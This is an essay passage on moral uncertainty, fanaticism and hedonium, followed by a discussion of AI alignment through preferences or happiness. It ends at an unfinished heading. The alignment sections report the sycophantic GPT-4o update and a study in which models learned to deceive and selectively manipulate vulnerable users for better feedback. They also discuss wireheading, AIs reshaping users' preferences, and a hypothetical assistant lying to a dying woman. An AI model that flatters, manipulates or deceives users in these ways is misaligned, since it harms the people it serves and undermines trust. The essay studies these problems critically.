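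Only expected choiceworthiness takes account of how much pleasure A would produce. It favours A if a preference unit is worth less than 6 hedons and B if it is worth more, so the trustee needs at least a rough exchange rate. Under the other rules, she would get the same answer if A were worth 101 hedons instead of 1,000.

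## Does a small chance that one account is true decide choices with vast stakes?

If the trustee maximises expected choiceworthiness, a theory she barely believes can decide what she does. Suppose she now has a credence of 0.99 in the preference theory and only 0.01 in hedonism. She can satisfy living people's desires, which is worth 1,000 preference units, or produce a million hedons that satisfy no desire the preference theory counts. If a hedon is worth one preference unit, the expected values are:

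- Pure happiness: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000
- People's desires: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990

She should produce the happiness, even though she is 99% sure it is worth nothing. Philosophers call this *swamping* or *fanaticism*. Hedonism would decide the choice here at any credence above about 0.1%. A different exchange rate would reverse the result if it made a preference unit worth more than about 10 hedons. But if she could produce a billion hedons, a preference unit would have to be worth more than about 10,000 hedons to reverse it.

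Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, give the example of a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. Four people live in the left room, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. In the right room, one person has visibly collapsed. The robot's program gives a credence of 0.99 to a utilitarian theory, which scores the left room at −1 and the right room at −2, and 0.01 to a theory of strict duties, which scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. The expected values are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters the right room, even though the theory with 99% of its credence favors the left.

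Szabo and colleagues also define the problem exactly. A rule is *k*-fanatical if, whatever theories and options we start with, we can add new theories with a combined credence of at most *k* that alone determine how the options rank, overriding the ranking the original theories would have given. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is *k*-fanatical for every *k* between 0 and 0.5, because we can make the differences between options on the new theory as large as we need. The proof shows that some possible theory could outweigh all the others. Whether hedonism is such a theory depends on how much pleasure anyone could produce.

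### How much pleasure could there be?

Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* gives reasons to expect a very large amount of pleasure, and their effects multiply. Suppose a civilisation has a thousand times as much energy to spend on minds as we do, its computers run each mind on a thousandth of the energy, and stripping the software down to what produces pleasure gains another factor of a thousand. The total is then a billion times as large. These factors are invented, but they show how quickly smaller gains multiply into a total that could outweigh a credence of 0.99.

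Shulman estimates the net pleasure from colonising the galaxy as

(expected hedonium × *H*) − (expected dolorium × *D*),

where *H* is the pleasure that hedonium yields per unit of energy and *D* is the pain that dolorium yields. His reason for expecting *H* and *D* to be equal is that pleasure and pain make similar demands on memory, decision-making and conscious reflection. The balance is then positive as long as there is more hedonium than dolorium. He thinks quite weak benevolence could ensure this, or a few agents who turn themselves into hedonium for their own enjoyment.

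A commenter on the essay objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasant states may also be rarer and harder to maintain than painful ones. Shulman replied that artificial minds needn't copy what evolution produced, which is also his answer about human pleasures.

Knutsson (2017) doubts that the question is clear enough to answer. He asks us to imagine comparing the energy needed for a unit of fear, a "fearon", with that needed for a unit of pride, a "pridon", which we couldn't do without knowing what the units were. One proposal is to define a hedon as the smallest difference in pleasure that a subject can notice. But engineers might then build something that registers an enormous number of these differences and still doesn't strike us as especially happy. Knutsson also points out that *H* and *D* leave out the resources needed to design the hardware and software,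 and pain might be easier to design for.

He accepts that future beings could feel more pleasure than humans do. However, swamping also requires the trustee to multiply an amount of pleasure by her credence. If pleasure doesn't come in amounts that we can add, she has no figure of a million to multiply by 0.01.

It is also unclear who would make hedonium. Another commenter argued that in open competition, civilisations that spend their resources on bliss would lose out to those that spend them on reproducing. Groups that did want hedonium would give their rivals a reason to threaten them with dolorium, so hedonium and dolorium might become more likely together. Suppose the trustee's project has a 51% chance of producing a million hedons and a 49% chance of producing equally great pain. Its expected value on hedonism is then only 20,000. Multiplied by her credence in hedonism, that is 200,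 which is less than the value of satisfying people's desires. If the chances were reversed, she would have a reason to prevent the project. But with a hundred times as much at stake, even the two-point difference would be enough for hedonism to outweigh the preference theory again.

The Center for Reducing Suffering describes desire-based and Epicurean views of pleasure on which no pleasure exceeds perfect contentment. On such a view, hedonium would be no better than the absence of any mind, though dolorium would still be terrible. Someone with a credence of 0.01 in hedonism may therefore have a lower credence in a version of it that favours hedonium.

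### Could satisfied desires be mass-produced too?

In the trustee's example, the stakes are a thousand times as large if hedonism is true as they are if the preference theory is true. This assumes either that only existing people's desires count or that satisfied desires would always take more resources to produce than pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give good reasons to doubt the second assumption. They argue that "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more wellbeing from resources than humans can, are possible on most popular accounts of wellbeing.

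In people, hunger limits the pleasure of eating, and boredom and tolerance reduce most other pleasures when we repeat them. Designers could free digital minds from these limits. To increase well-being on a preference-based account, they could instead make minds whose desires are very easy to satisfy. The paper's examples include a desire that at least fourteen stars exist and a desire that someone press a particular red button at least once. The first desire is already satisfied, so a mind that has it needs only the resources to run.

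Many desire theorists would refuse to count desires like these. They might require a desire to be reasonable, or require the being to endorse it and feel joy or stress depending on whether it is satisfied. Shulman and Bostrom think designers could probably meet such requirements, because virtual reality could provide close equivalents of love, knowledge, friendship and achievement. These minds would need more resources than minds that care about stars, but probably still far fewer than human lives need.

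Suppose the trustee could spend the money on a million preference units of this kind, in minds that feel nothing.

| Option | Hedons | Preference units | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people's desires | 0 | 1,000 | 990 |
| Hedonium | 1,000,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Minds with easy desires | 0 | 1,000,000 | 990,000 |

Hedonism no longer decides the choice, because hedonium would have to contain 99 million hedons to match the other kind of digital mind. But the case for living people is even weaker than before, since both kinds of digital mind now outweigh them. The argument from vast stakes therefore supports mass-producing digital minds in general more than it supports pure happiness.

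A desire theorist can avoid this if she thinks that creating and satisfying new desires does no good. The new minds are then worth nothing on her view, and hedonism can again decide her choice. But she would need to be very sure of that view. If she has a credence of 0.01 in hedonism, 0.01 in a theory that counts new satisfied desires, and 0.98 in one that doesn't, the minds with easy desires have an expected value of 10,000, the same as hedonium.

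Designers might also try to give minds extremely *strong* desires. This is less straightforward, because multiplying all the numbers representing a mind's preferences by a million changes nothing it would choose. We could compare two minds by giving them equal influence, but Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a person. Giving two moral theories an equal say raises the same difficulty, but it matters more for minds because thermostats are so cheap.

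There is also little reason to expect that the best minds to produce would be the size of ours. If wellbeing grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, a total view favours vast numbers of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, a few gigantic ones. Human-sized minds would be best only if a threshold or bend in the relationship between resources and wellbeing happened to fall near our size.

### Does wellbeing require consciousness?

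According to hedonism, computing hardware has no wellbeing unless it is conscious. If the trustee thinks there is a 10% chance that her hedonium would feel anything, its expected value falls from 10,000 to 1,000. A desire theorist might not need to make this reduction. If a desire is just a state that helps to explain how a goal-directed system behaves, software can have desires whether or not it feels anything, and the minds with easy desires keep their expected value of 990,000. If desires count only in conscious beings, and the hardware is equally likely to be conscious in each case, both values fall by the same proportion.

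In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing AI systems may have wellbeing. Their main example is the *language agent*, a program that stores observations, goals and plans as text and uses a large language model to reason about them. In 2023, Park and colleagues put several such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plan.

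The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On most philosophical theories of desire, a state that guides behaviour in this way is a desire.
2. On the desire theory, it is good for a being to have its desires satisfied.
3. A being doesn't also have to be conscious for things to be good for it.

If so, a successful party is good for the agent that planned it. The conclusion is less secure on other accounts.

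| Account | What the system needs | Do language agents have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism, with pleasure as a feeling | Conscious pleasure | Probably not |
| Hedonism, with pleasure as an attitude | To want its own representations, or to be pleased that something is so | Possibly |
| Desire theory | Desires | Yes, on most theories of desire |
| Objective list theory | Goods such as knowledge and achievement | Plausibly, to some degree |

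Some desire theorists would require more than the table does. Heathwood, for instance, counts only genuine attraction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action if its disposition to act that way comes from ordinary reasoning about its basic goals, and not from something like a drug that hijacks the system. That rules out the addict, but it may not capture what Heathwood meant, because an agent could reason flawlessly towards a goal written in a text file without finding the goal at all appealing.

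The third premise is the most controversial. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that things can go better or worse for a person without any change in her experience, as when a desire comes true while she is asleep. They also imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. Suppose we gave it a single permanent experience of a blank white field. It would now be conscious, but it's hard to believe that this would make its achievements good for it. Adding a constant, mild pleasure doesn't seem to make that any more believable.

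This is a good argument against the claim that any consciousness would be enough. It is weaker against someone who thinks a desire matters only if the being consciously feels its pull. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call such kinds of desire ad hoc, but a desire theorist who already excludes the addict's craving has some independent reason to consider how desires feel. She can also answer the sleeper example by requiring only the *capacity* for consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a being might then qualify without ever having had an experience, which seems to defeat the purpose of the requirement.

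Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view may also attribute wellbeing to too many things. A novelist could work out what her characters would do from their beliefs and desires, and a company such as Microsoft seems to have goals. To exclude these cases, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a being has no desires of its own if its behaviour is explained by someone else's thoughts about that behaviour, as a marionette's is. But this condition may also exclude language agents. When an agent in Smallville acts, the language model predicts what a person with certain goals would do, much as the novelist does. They doubt that language models on their own have stable enough desires to count as agents, but under their condition a puppeteer needs only beliefs about what the puppet is doing.

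### Two routes to moral status

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, make a more cautious case, which doesn't depend on choosing between these accounts. A *moral patient* is a being that matters morally for its own sake. They argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be moral patients by about 2035, and they describe two routes:

- Consciousness may be enough for being a moral patient, and certain computational features that AI systems will soon have may be enough for consciousness. One candidate is a *global workspace*, which collects information from specialised processes and broadcasts it back to them.
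- Robust agency may be enough for being a moral patient, and certain forms of planning, reasoning and action selection that AI systems will soon have may be enough for robust agency.

These only roughly match the two accounts of wellbeing. A being might be conscious without feeling anything good or bad, and a hedonist would deny that its life could go well or badly. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that killing such a being would still seem wrong.

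As a simple illustration, Long and colleagues suppose a 30–50% chance that some kind of computation is enough for consciousness and, if it is, a 30–50% chance that a particular system is conscious. The system then has a 9–25% chance of being conscious. A 2023 survey by some of the same researchers found no existing system that seemed very likely to be conscious, but also no clear technical barrier to building a system with the features that leading theories require.

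Better evidence about one route may tell us little about the other. If a language model consistently gave up something it was trained to obtain to avoid a certain kind of task, then on many theories of desire this would be some evidence that it wants to avoid the task. It would be much weaker evidence that the task feels unpleasant. To assess consciousness, Long and colleagues recommend looking less at behaviour and more at a system's internal workings.

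Given this uncertainty, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommend extreme caution and say it would be wrong to lower an AI's wellbeing without an offsetting benefit. But caution doesn't always favor protecting AIs. Long and colleagues note that people could neglect beings that matter, or could sacrifice the interests of humans and animals for objects that have none. Swamping makes the second mistake more likely, because a small chance that a billion programs have wellbeing can outweigh the certain wellbeing of one person.

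### Putting a ceiling on value

The trustee could avoid swamping if the value of pleasure had a limit. Suppose that, according to hedonism, *h* hedons are worth 50,000*h*/(*h* + 50,000), which never reaches 50,000. With a credence of 0.01, hedonism then contributes less than 500 to the expected value of any option, so satisfying people's desires, which contributes 990, always has the higher expected value.

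MacAskill and colleagues describe bounded value as the standard response to the problem but think it has severe drawbacks. One is that the value of an act depends on the past. On this formula, a million hedons are worth about 47,600 if the universe has contained no pleasure before, but only about 1,200 if it has already contained a million hedons. The trustee would therefore have to find out how much pleasure past creatures, including dinosaurs, had felt before she could decide what to do with the money.

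A ceiling solves the problem within a theory, but she can't be certain that there is a ceiling, so she faces the same problem again. Suppose she splits her credence in hedonism, giving 0.009 to the version with the ceiling and 0.001 to one without it, and that when there are few hedons, each has the same value on both versions. The version without the ceiling contributes 1,000 by itself, so hedonium still wins.

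### Changing the scale

Equalising the variance of the two theories also prevents swamping, because when there are only two options, the theory with the higher credence always decides the choice. But if there is a fact about how hedons compare with preference units, it makes no difference under this rule, even when a trillion hedons are at stake.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest a subtler remedy with the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in an absolutist theory on which no consequences could justify lying. If lying is infinitely bad on that theory, the lie's expected value is infinitely negative, and Doug should let the ten people die. But this assumes that saving a life has the same value on both theories. We could assume instead that lying is equally bad on both, so that saving lives is infinitely important on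 utilitarianism. If Doug gives even a little credence to this second way of comparing the theories, he should lie.

The result is sensible, but it depends on holding absolutism fixed and dividing Doug's credence between two versions of utilitarianism. If he instead held utilitarianism fixed and divided his credence between two versions of absolutism, the version on which lying is infinitely bad would decide the choice against lying.

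The trustee would have the same trouble. Suppose she thinks a preference unit is equally likely to be worth one hedon or 1,000 hedons. If she measures everything in preference units, hedonium's million hedons are worth either 1,000,000 or 1,000 units, an average of 500,500. With a credence of 0.01, that gives hedonium an expected value of about 5,000, compared with 990 for people's desires. If she measures everything in hedons, the 1,000 preference units from people's desires are worth either 1,000 or 1,000,000 hedons, again an average of 500,500. With a credence of 0.99, that gives people's desires an expected value of about 495,000, compared with 10,000 for hedonium. This is the two envelopes problem again, so dividing her credence between exchange rates doesn't reliably protect her from swamping.

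### Ignoring small credences

A rule of ignoring very unlikely theories would have two problems. First, the trustee's 1% credence in hedonism isn't very low, and people sensibly insure their homes against smaller risks. If she ignored only credences below one in a million, hedonism would still decide her choice. Second, a fixed threshold, like the favourite-theory rule, makes too much depend on how she counts theories. She could divide her 1% equally among 20,000 slightly different versions of hedonism, each of which would fall below one in a million, and then ignore them all.

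Giving hedonism a credence of zero would be worse. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this is usually understood to mean being certain that no evidence could ever change one's mind. That would be overconfident even about absolutism, and hedonism deserves to be taken much more seriously than absolutism.

Szabo and colleagues instead propose two rules that limit the influence of extreme values. For each option, a *trimmed mean* discards the theories that assign the highest and lowest values, up to a set share of credence at each end, and averages the rest. The *highest median* rule uses only the middle value. They prove that a trimmed mean is not fanatical for credences up to the share it discards, and that the median rule is never fanatical.

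Both rules would have the trustee satisfy people's desires. But suppose her credence in hedonism rises, and she uses a trimmed mean that discards up to 10% at each end. At 10%, the million hedons are ignored. At 11%, they have a value of 110,000, against 890 for people's desires. It's hard to see why one percentage point should matter so much. The median rule avoids the jump at 10%, but it gives hedonism no influence until her credence in it reaches a half. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

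### Sharing the resources

If a budget were split by bargaining between the two theories, and returns were proportional to spending, hedonism would get about 1% of the money. That would produce 10,000 hedons, and the rest would produce 990 preference units. Hedonism's share wouldn't grow if pleasure became a thousand times cheaper to produce, so it wouldn't swamp the other theory.

A compromise may do much better than that by each theory's standards. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. The last option is about 99.99% as good as possible for someone who wants the largest total. It may also be more than 90% as good as possible for humans, because digital minds could create so much wealth that even a tiny share would make people very rich.

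Suppose the super-beneficiaries are hedonium and the small share gives people 900 of their 1,000 preference units. Even someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness may then choose to share.

| Option | If hedonium could yield a million hedons | If it could yield a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to people | 990 | 990 |
| 99.99% to hedonium, 0.01% to people | 10,890 | 9,999,891 |
| Everything to hedonium | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |

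With a million hedons at stake, keeping people's small share gives up very little pleasure and is worth it. With a billion at stake, even 0.01% of the resources could produce enough pleasure to outweigh everything people would lose. So someone who wants to guarantee people's share can't rely on maximising expected choiceworthiness and needs a rule such as bargaining, or a right that protects what people already have.

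The compromise also works only because there is a limit to how much living people can use. If the preference theory also counts new satisfied desires, both theories favour devoting all resources to digital minds but disagree about which kind. The best compromise might be minds that feel great pleasure and also have the desires that a desire theorist cares about. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many more resources such minds would need than minds with only one of these goods.

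### Accepting the result

The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested that we might simply accept fanatical conclusions, however strange they seem. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this is impossible when infinite values are involved. Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have a chance of being infinitely bad, so Doug can't rank them by expected value. They add that ordinary uncertainty raises the same problem, since nobody can rule out an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers enter. A solution to that problem would probably work here too, but they don't think anyone has found a fully satisfactory one.

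Hedonium's value could be enormous without being infinite, so the trustee can accept swamping without that difficulty. If her credence in hedonism is around 0.38, it wouldn't be strange for very large hedonic stakes to decide her choice. But if she accepts swamping at every credence, she must also accept it from theories she finds far less likely than hedonism. A theory with a credence of one in ten thousand and a trillion units at stake has an expected value of 100 million, far more than anything in her table. Her choices would then depend on the theories she has thought about least, and on credences and exchange rates that she could easily get wrong by a factor of a hundred.

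## What happens when an AI is told to maximise satisfied preferences or happiness?

The trustee could stop and reconsider whenever a rule led to a strange conclusion. If she told an AI system to maximise happiness or satisfied preferences, it might not stop, and a capable enough system could pursue a slightly mistaken objective much further than she would. Developers give today's chatbots neither objective, but train them partly on people's ratings, which are easy to mistake for a measure of pleasure or satisfied preferences.

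### How developers train on ratings

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describe the usual steps:

1. Developers train a model to predict a very large collection of text.
2. They train it further on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by other models.
3. People compare or rate responses, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these judgements.
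4. The first model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the first model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

The last two steps are called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Developers now combine the scores with other signals, such as whether an answer is correct or safe, but human feedback is still central.

To turn choices into scores, researchers usually assume that people choose somewhat randomly but favour whatever is better for them. The probability of choosing option *c* is then proportional to *e* raised to the power of *βU*(*c*), where *U*(*c*) is the option's expected utility and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If *β* is 1 and 75% of raters prefer one response to another, the preferred response must score about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) higher. The gap would be the same whether the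 other 25% slightly disliked the preferred response or found it appalling.

The scores also may not represent what raters want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that raters usually judge how good a response is of its kind, for instance how well it follows instructions. Someone who hates liver can pick the better of two liver recipes without wanting either or enjoying the task.

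A thumbs-up from an ordinary user is closer to a preference, but she usually gives it before she knows how the advice will turn out. Suppose she wants to avoid losing her savings and asks whether her business plan will work. An answer that praises the plan may please her and get a thumbs-up. On the standard desire theory, what matters is whether she keeps her savings. On hedonism, her pleasure at the praise counts, but so does her later misery if she loses them.

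### Flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with people too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no pre-release evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update because of their reactions, a decision it later called wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions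 on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the old version the next day. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about flattery itself in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

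They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In each, some participants got replies that endorsed their behaviour and others got replies that disapproved of it. The last two columns compare the first group with the second.

| Participants | Task | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Imagine a conflict and read a reply, in a warm or neutral style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
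| 801 | The same, with the reply labelled as from a person or an AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| 800 | Discuss a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments where everyone knew the replies came from an AI, participants were also 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Neither a neutral style nor an AI label significantly reduced the flattery's effect on their judgement.

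However, the experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so disapproval may account for some of the difference. In the live chats, nobody had independently judged who was at fault, and some participants may have been correct to think they were in the right. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions after one conversation, not their later relationships or happiness. The results clearly show that people prefer replies that make them less willing to apologise, but concluding that the replies made their lives worse requires a further assumption.

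Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, used automated tools to check 1.5 million real conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, for signs that a user might come to believe falsehoods, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Risks were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

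Some of these users treated Claude as a companion with authority over them. They called it "Master" or "daddy", asked its permission for basic decisions and said it knew better than they did. Others asked it to script their romantic messages, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges, and appeared to send what it wrote with little or no change. A few later regretted sending them and said things like "it wasn't me".

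Someone who regrets a message like this was offered exactly what he asked for and may have been pleased with it at the time. But he may have had a stronger desire for the relationship to rest on his own words, and a desire theorist can say that this desire went unsatisfied. A hedonist can point to how he felt afterwards, so on either account his approval was a poor guide to his wellbeing. The users who submitted to Claude are a harder case, because some people may really want to defer. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, and allow that the high ratings could reflect a lasting desire for it.

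### A machine that is unsure what people want

If ratings are a bad target, a developer could aim at people's actual preferences. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that machines should try to satisfy human preferences, but start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. He illustrates the danger of the alternative with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for, which wasn't what he really wanted.

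Suppose an assistant could cancel a user's holiday to save her money. It thinks there is a 0.9 probability that cancelling would be worth 10 to her and a 0.1 probability that it would be worth −20. Cancelling without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the assistant asks first and cancels only if she wants it to, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. An assistant that was certain she wanted to cancel would have no reason to ask her or to let her stop it.

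This is an advantage, but it depends on her behaviour being good evidence of what she wants. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that many sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour. A monk who refuses food may want to fast, or he may want to eat and lack the courage to break a rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that even favouring simpler explanations can't rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. To learn what someone wants from what he does, a machine needs assumptions about how he makes mistakes, and it can't get those from his behaviour alone.

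### Which preferences, and whose?

Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI could align with. Suppose a man who is trying to give up gambling tells his assistant, "Find me something fun to do tonight." He usually ends up on a betting site.

| Target | What the assistant might suggest |
|---|---|
| His instructions | Anything that counts as fun, however impractical |
| What he intends | A pleasant evening within his budget |
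| The preferences his behaviour reveals | The betting site |
| What he would want if rational and informed | Whatever he would choose knowing the odds and his likely losses |
| His interests | Something good for him, such as dinner with friends |
| Moral values | The same dinner, unless he has promised to look after his sister's children |

Gabriel objects to revealed preferences because people often want things that harm them, want to control or hurt others, or want little because they have had little. Informed preferences avoid some mistakes, but a fully informed person could still want to gamble away his savings or hurt someone.

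Gabriel thinks an AI should follow moral principles, which can allow it to follow people's instructions while limiting what they may ask for. He thinks developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can fairly accept, and that they don't have to discover the true moral theory first. That seems right for a system that serves millions of people, but it changes the question from what is good for a person to what she could reasonably ask of a shared system.

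Combining different people's preferences is difficult too. Some researchers appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If each person's preferences and the AI's all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, everyone has the same beliefs about the facts, and the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

*U*(*x*) = *w₁U₁*(*x*) + *w₂U₂*(*x*) + … + *wₙUₙ*(*x*)

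These conditions don't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, but these mean little until different people's utilities have a common unit. The cook had the same problem with hedons and preference units.

In practice, developers pool the judgements of many raters. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, other researchers have shown that this amounts to the Borda rule, which uses the order of people's preferences but ignores their strength. Suppose 60 users would each gain 1 unit of enjoyment from a demeaning joke and 40 would each lose 10. The joke causes a net loss of 340 units, but if these users compare it with a harmless joke worth 0 to everyone, the demeaning one wins by 60 votes to 40. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to the people whom such content would hurt most. That would probably give better results, but justifying it requires a reason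 beyond the preferences themselves.

### An incentive to change what people want

An AI told to maximise satisfied preferences could also raise its score by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. This would be a gradual version of what the desire machine does by surgery. Suppose a user wants to learn the piano, and her assistant can satisfy that desire only to a level of 6. It could instead nudge her towards wanting short videos, a desire it can satisfy to a level of 9. If its score depends on the preferences she has at the time, this change raises the score by 3.

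A developer could score the assistant only by the preferences the user started with. It would then gain nothing from the nudge, but it might also steer her away from a new friend who would get her interested in chess. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models such cases mathematically and compares eight definitions of alignment. Each definition either risks causing unwanted influence or is too cautious, so there may be no simple solution.

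Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find a similar incentive in systems that take on a new goal with each instruction. If such a system maximises its total score across all instructions, it benefits from persuading the user to give it easier ones. In principle, developers could remove the incentive by building a system that compares outcomes only within the same sequence of instructions. That system would have no incentive to make the user ask for a limerick instead of a sonnet, but it would still aim to write the requested poem well. It's unclear how to build such a system at scale.

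Manipulation can already arise in training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else.

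Such a small group can be enough. Suppose, for example, that honest answers get an average rating of 0.7 from everyone, while manipulative ones get 1 from vulnerable users and 0.2 from others.

- Honest with everyone: 0.7
- Manipulative with everyone: 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.216
- Manipulative only with vulnerable users: 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.706

Training favours the third policy, and a developer who checks a few hundred random conversations might see almost nothing wrong. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, so we can't infer from the experiments how common the problem is in practice. But the experiments show that a model can learn to manipulate users even if its developers don't intend it to and don't reward manipulation on average.

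OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people soon regret. It would help less against a system that had enough time to change what people regret.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should instead meet the standards of its role, and that everyone affected should help set those standards. A good assistant admits that it may not know what a person values, leaves hard choices to her, lets her values develop without manipulating them, and won't harm others on her behalf. Developers can train a model on people's judgements about whether it meets these standards. In one sense, they already do this when they ask raters whether an answer is helpful or harmless.

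Later critics mostly agree about the problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their conversations with AI systems, so satisfying those preferences can't show whether a system respects people or has shaped what they want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that training methods, even those meant to reflect diverse views, still treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that proposals to correct preferences for bias or addiction must rely on outside ideas about what is good. This seems right about addiction but less convincing about preferences over one's own preferences, since a smoker's wish to lose his craving is itself something he wants.

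The workshop paper *Position* (2026) goes further, arguing that even coherent, legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, so AI should follow our aspirations instead. But somebody has to decide which aspirations count, and a defender of preferences can reply that asking people what they want is the best protection against having others decide for them. Role standards don't fully escape the problem either, because an assistant that must let values grow without manipulating them needs the distinction between good and bad influence that preference theories lack. The advantage of the standards is that people can often recognise manipulation in a particular case, even if nobody can define it.

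None of this refutes the desire theory of wellbeing. Someone can accept the theory and still not want a powerful machine to maximise the satisfaction of her desires, because the machine might alter those desires.

### A happiness target

A happiness target seems to avoid the incentive to change preferences, since pleasure counts regardless of what people want. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine giving this target to a "Golem Genie", which has enormous power and follows its instructions literally. The genie's actions depend on how we define pleasure.

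If pleasure is what certain "hedonic hotspots" in the brain add to a sensation, the genie could use drugs or surgery to add as much pleasure as possible to everything we feel. Or it could rebuild our brains so that lying still on the ground was blissful, which would be much easier to arrange than an interesting life. If pleasure is anything that works as a reward signal, the genie could make trillions of tiny digital minds and set each one's signal to the highest number possible. If it weren't restricted to humans, it might replace us with copies of the smallest mind that can repeat one perfect experience.

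A hedonist shouldn't treat all these outcomes as the same kind of failure. A high reward signal is just a number in a program, so if nobody feels anything, the genie has used a mistaken definition of happiness and produced nothing of value on her view. The blissful people on the ground really are happy, so if she objects to their condition, she has to explain what they lack other than pleasure. Total hedonism also favours replacing humanity with the copies if they are conscious and contain more pleasure.

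An AI whose only goal is a high reward signal might also take control of whatever produces the signal and ignore its task, which researchers call *wireheading*. Muehlhauser and Helm set this case aside because they are interested in systems with goals about the world. Such a system wouldn't achieve its goals by raising a number in its own memory, but it would still have a reason to stimulate us.

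An AI told to maximise happiness can have reason to lie. Suppose a woman with a week to live asks an assistant whether her estranged son has forgiven her, and he hasn't. The truth would leave her with 10 units of happiness and a convincing lie with 40. She wants to know the truth, so maximising satisfied preferences favours honesty if this desire is strong enough, while maximising happiness favours the lie. Hedonists usually answer that lies are discovered and destroy trust, which is a good reason for people to be honest. It is a weaker reason for an AI that could keep her from discovering the lie by controlling what she hears for the rest of the week.

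We wouldn't be safe if an AI were told to maximise satisfied preferences instead of happiness. Muehlhauser and Helm think it would be easier for the AI to rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground than to build a utopia that satisfied our present desires. Those desires are often inconsistent, and satisfying one person's can frustrate another's. So people might end up lying on the ground whichever of the two goals the AI was given.

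The genie that takes requests literally seems less realistic now than it did in 2012, since language models can usually tell what an ordinary request means. But the flattering version of GPT-4o could flatter users without misunderstanding them, because training had made it more likely to give responses they liked. Understanding people well can make this kind of flattery worse.

### Could hedonium be what we want?

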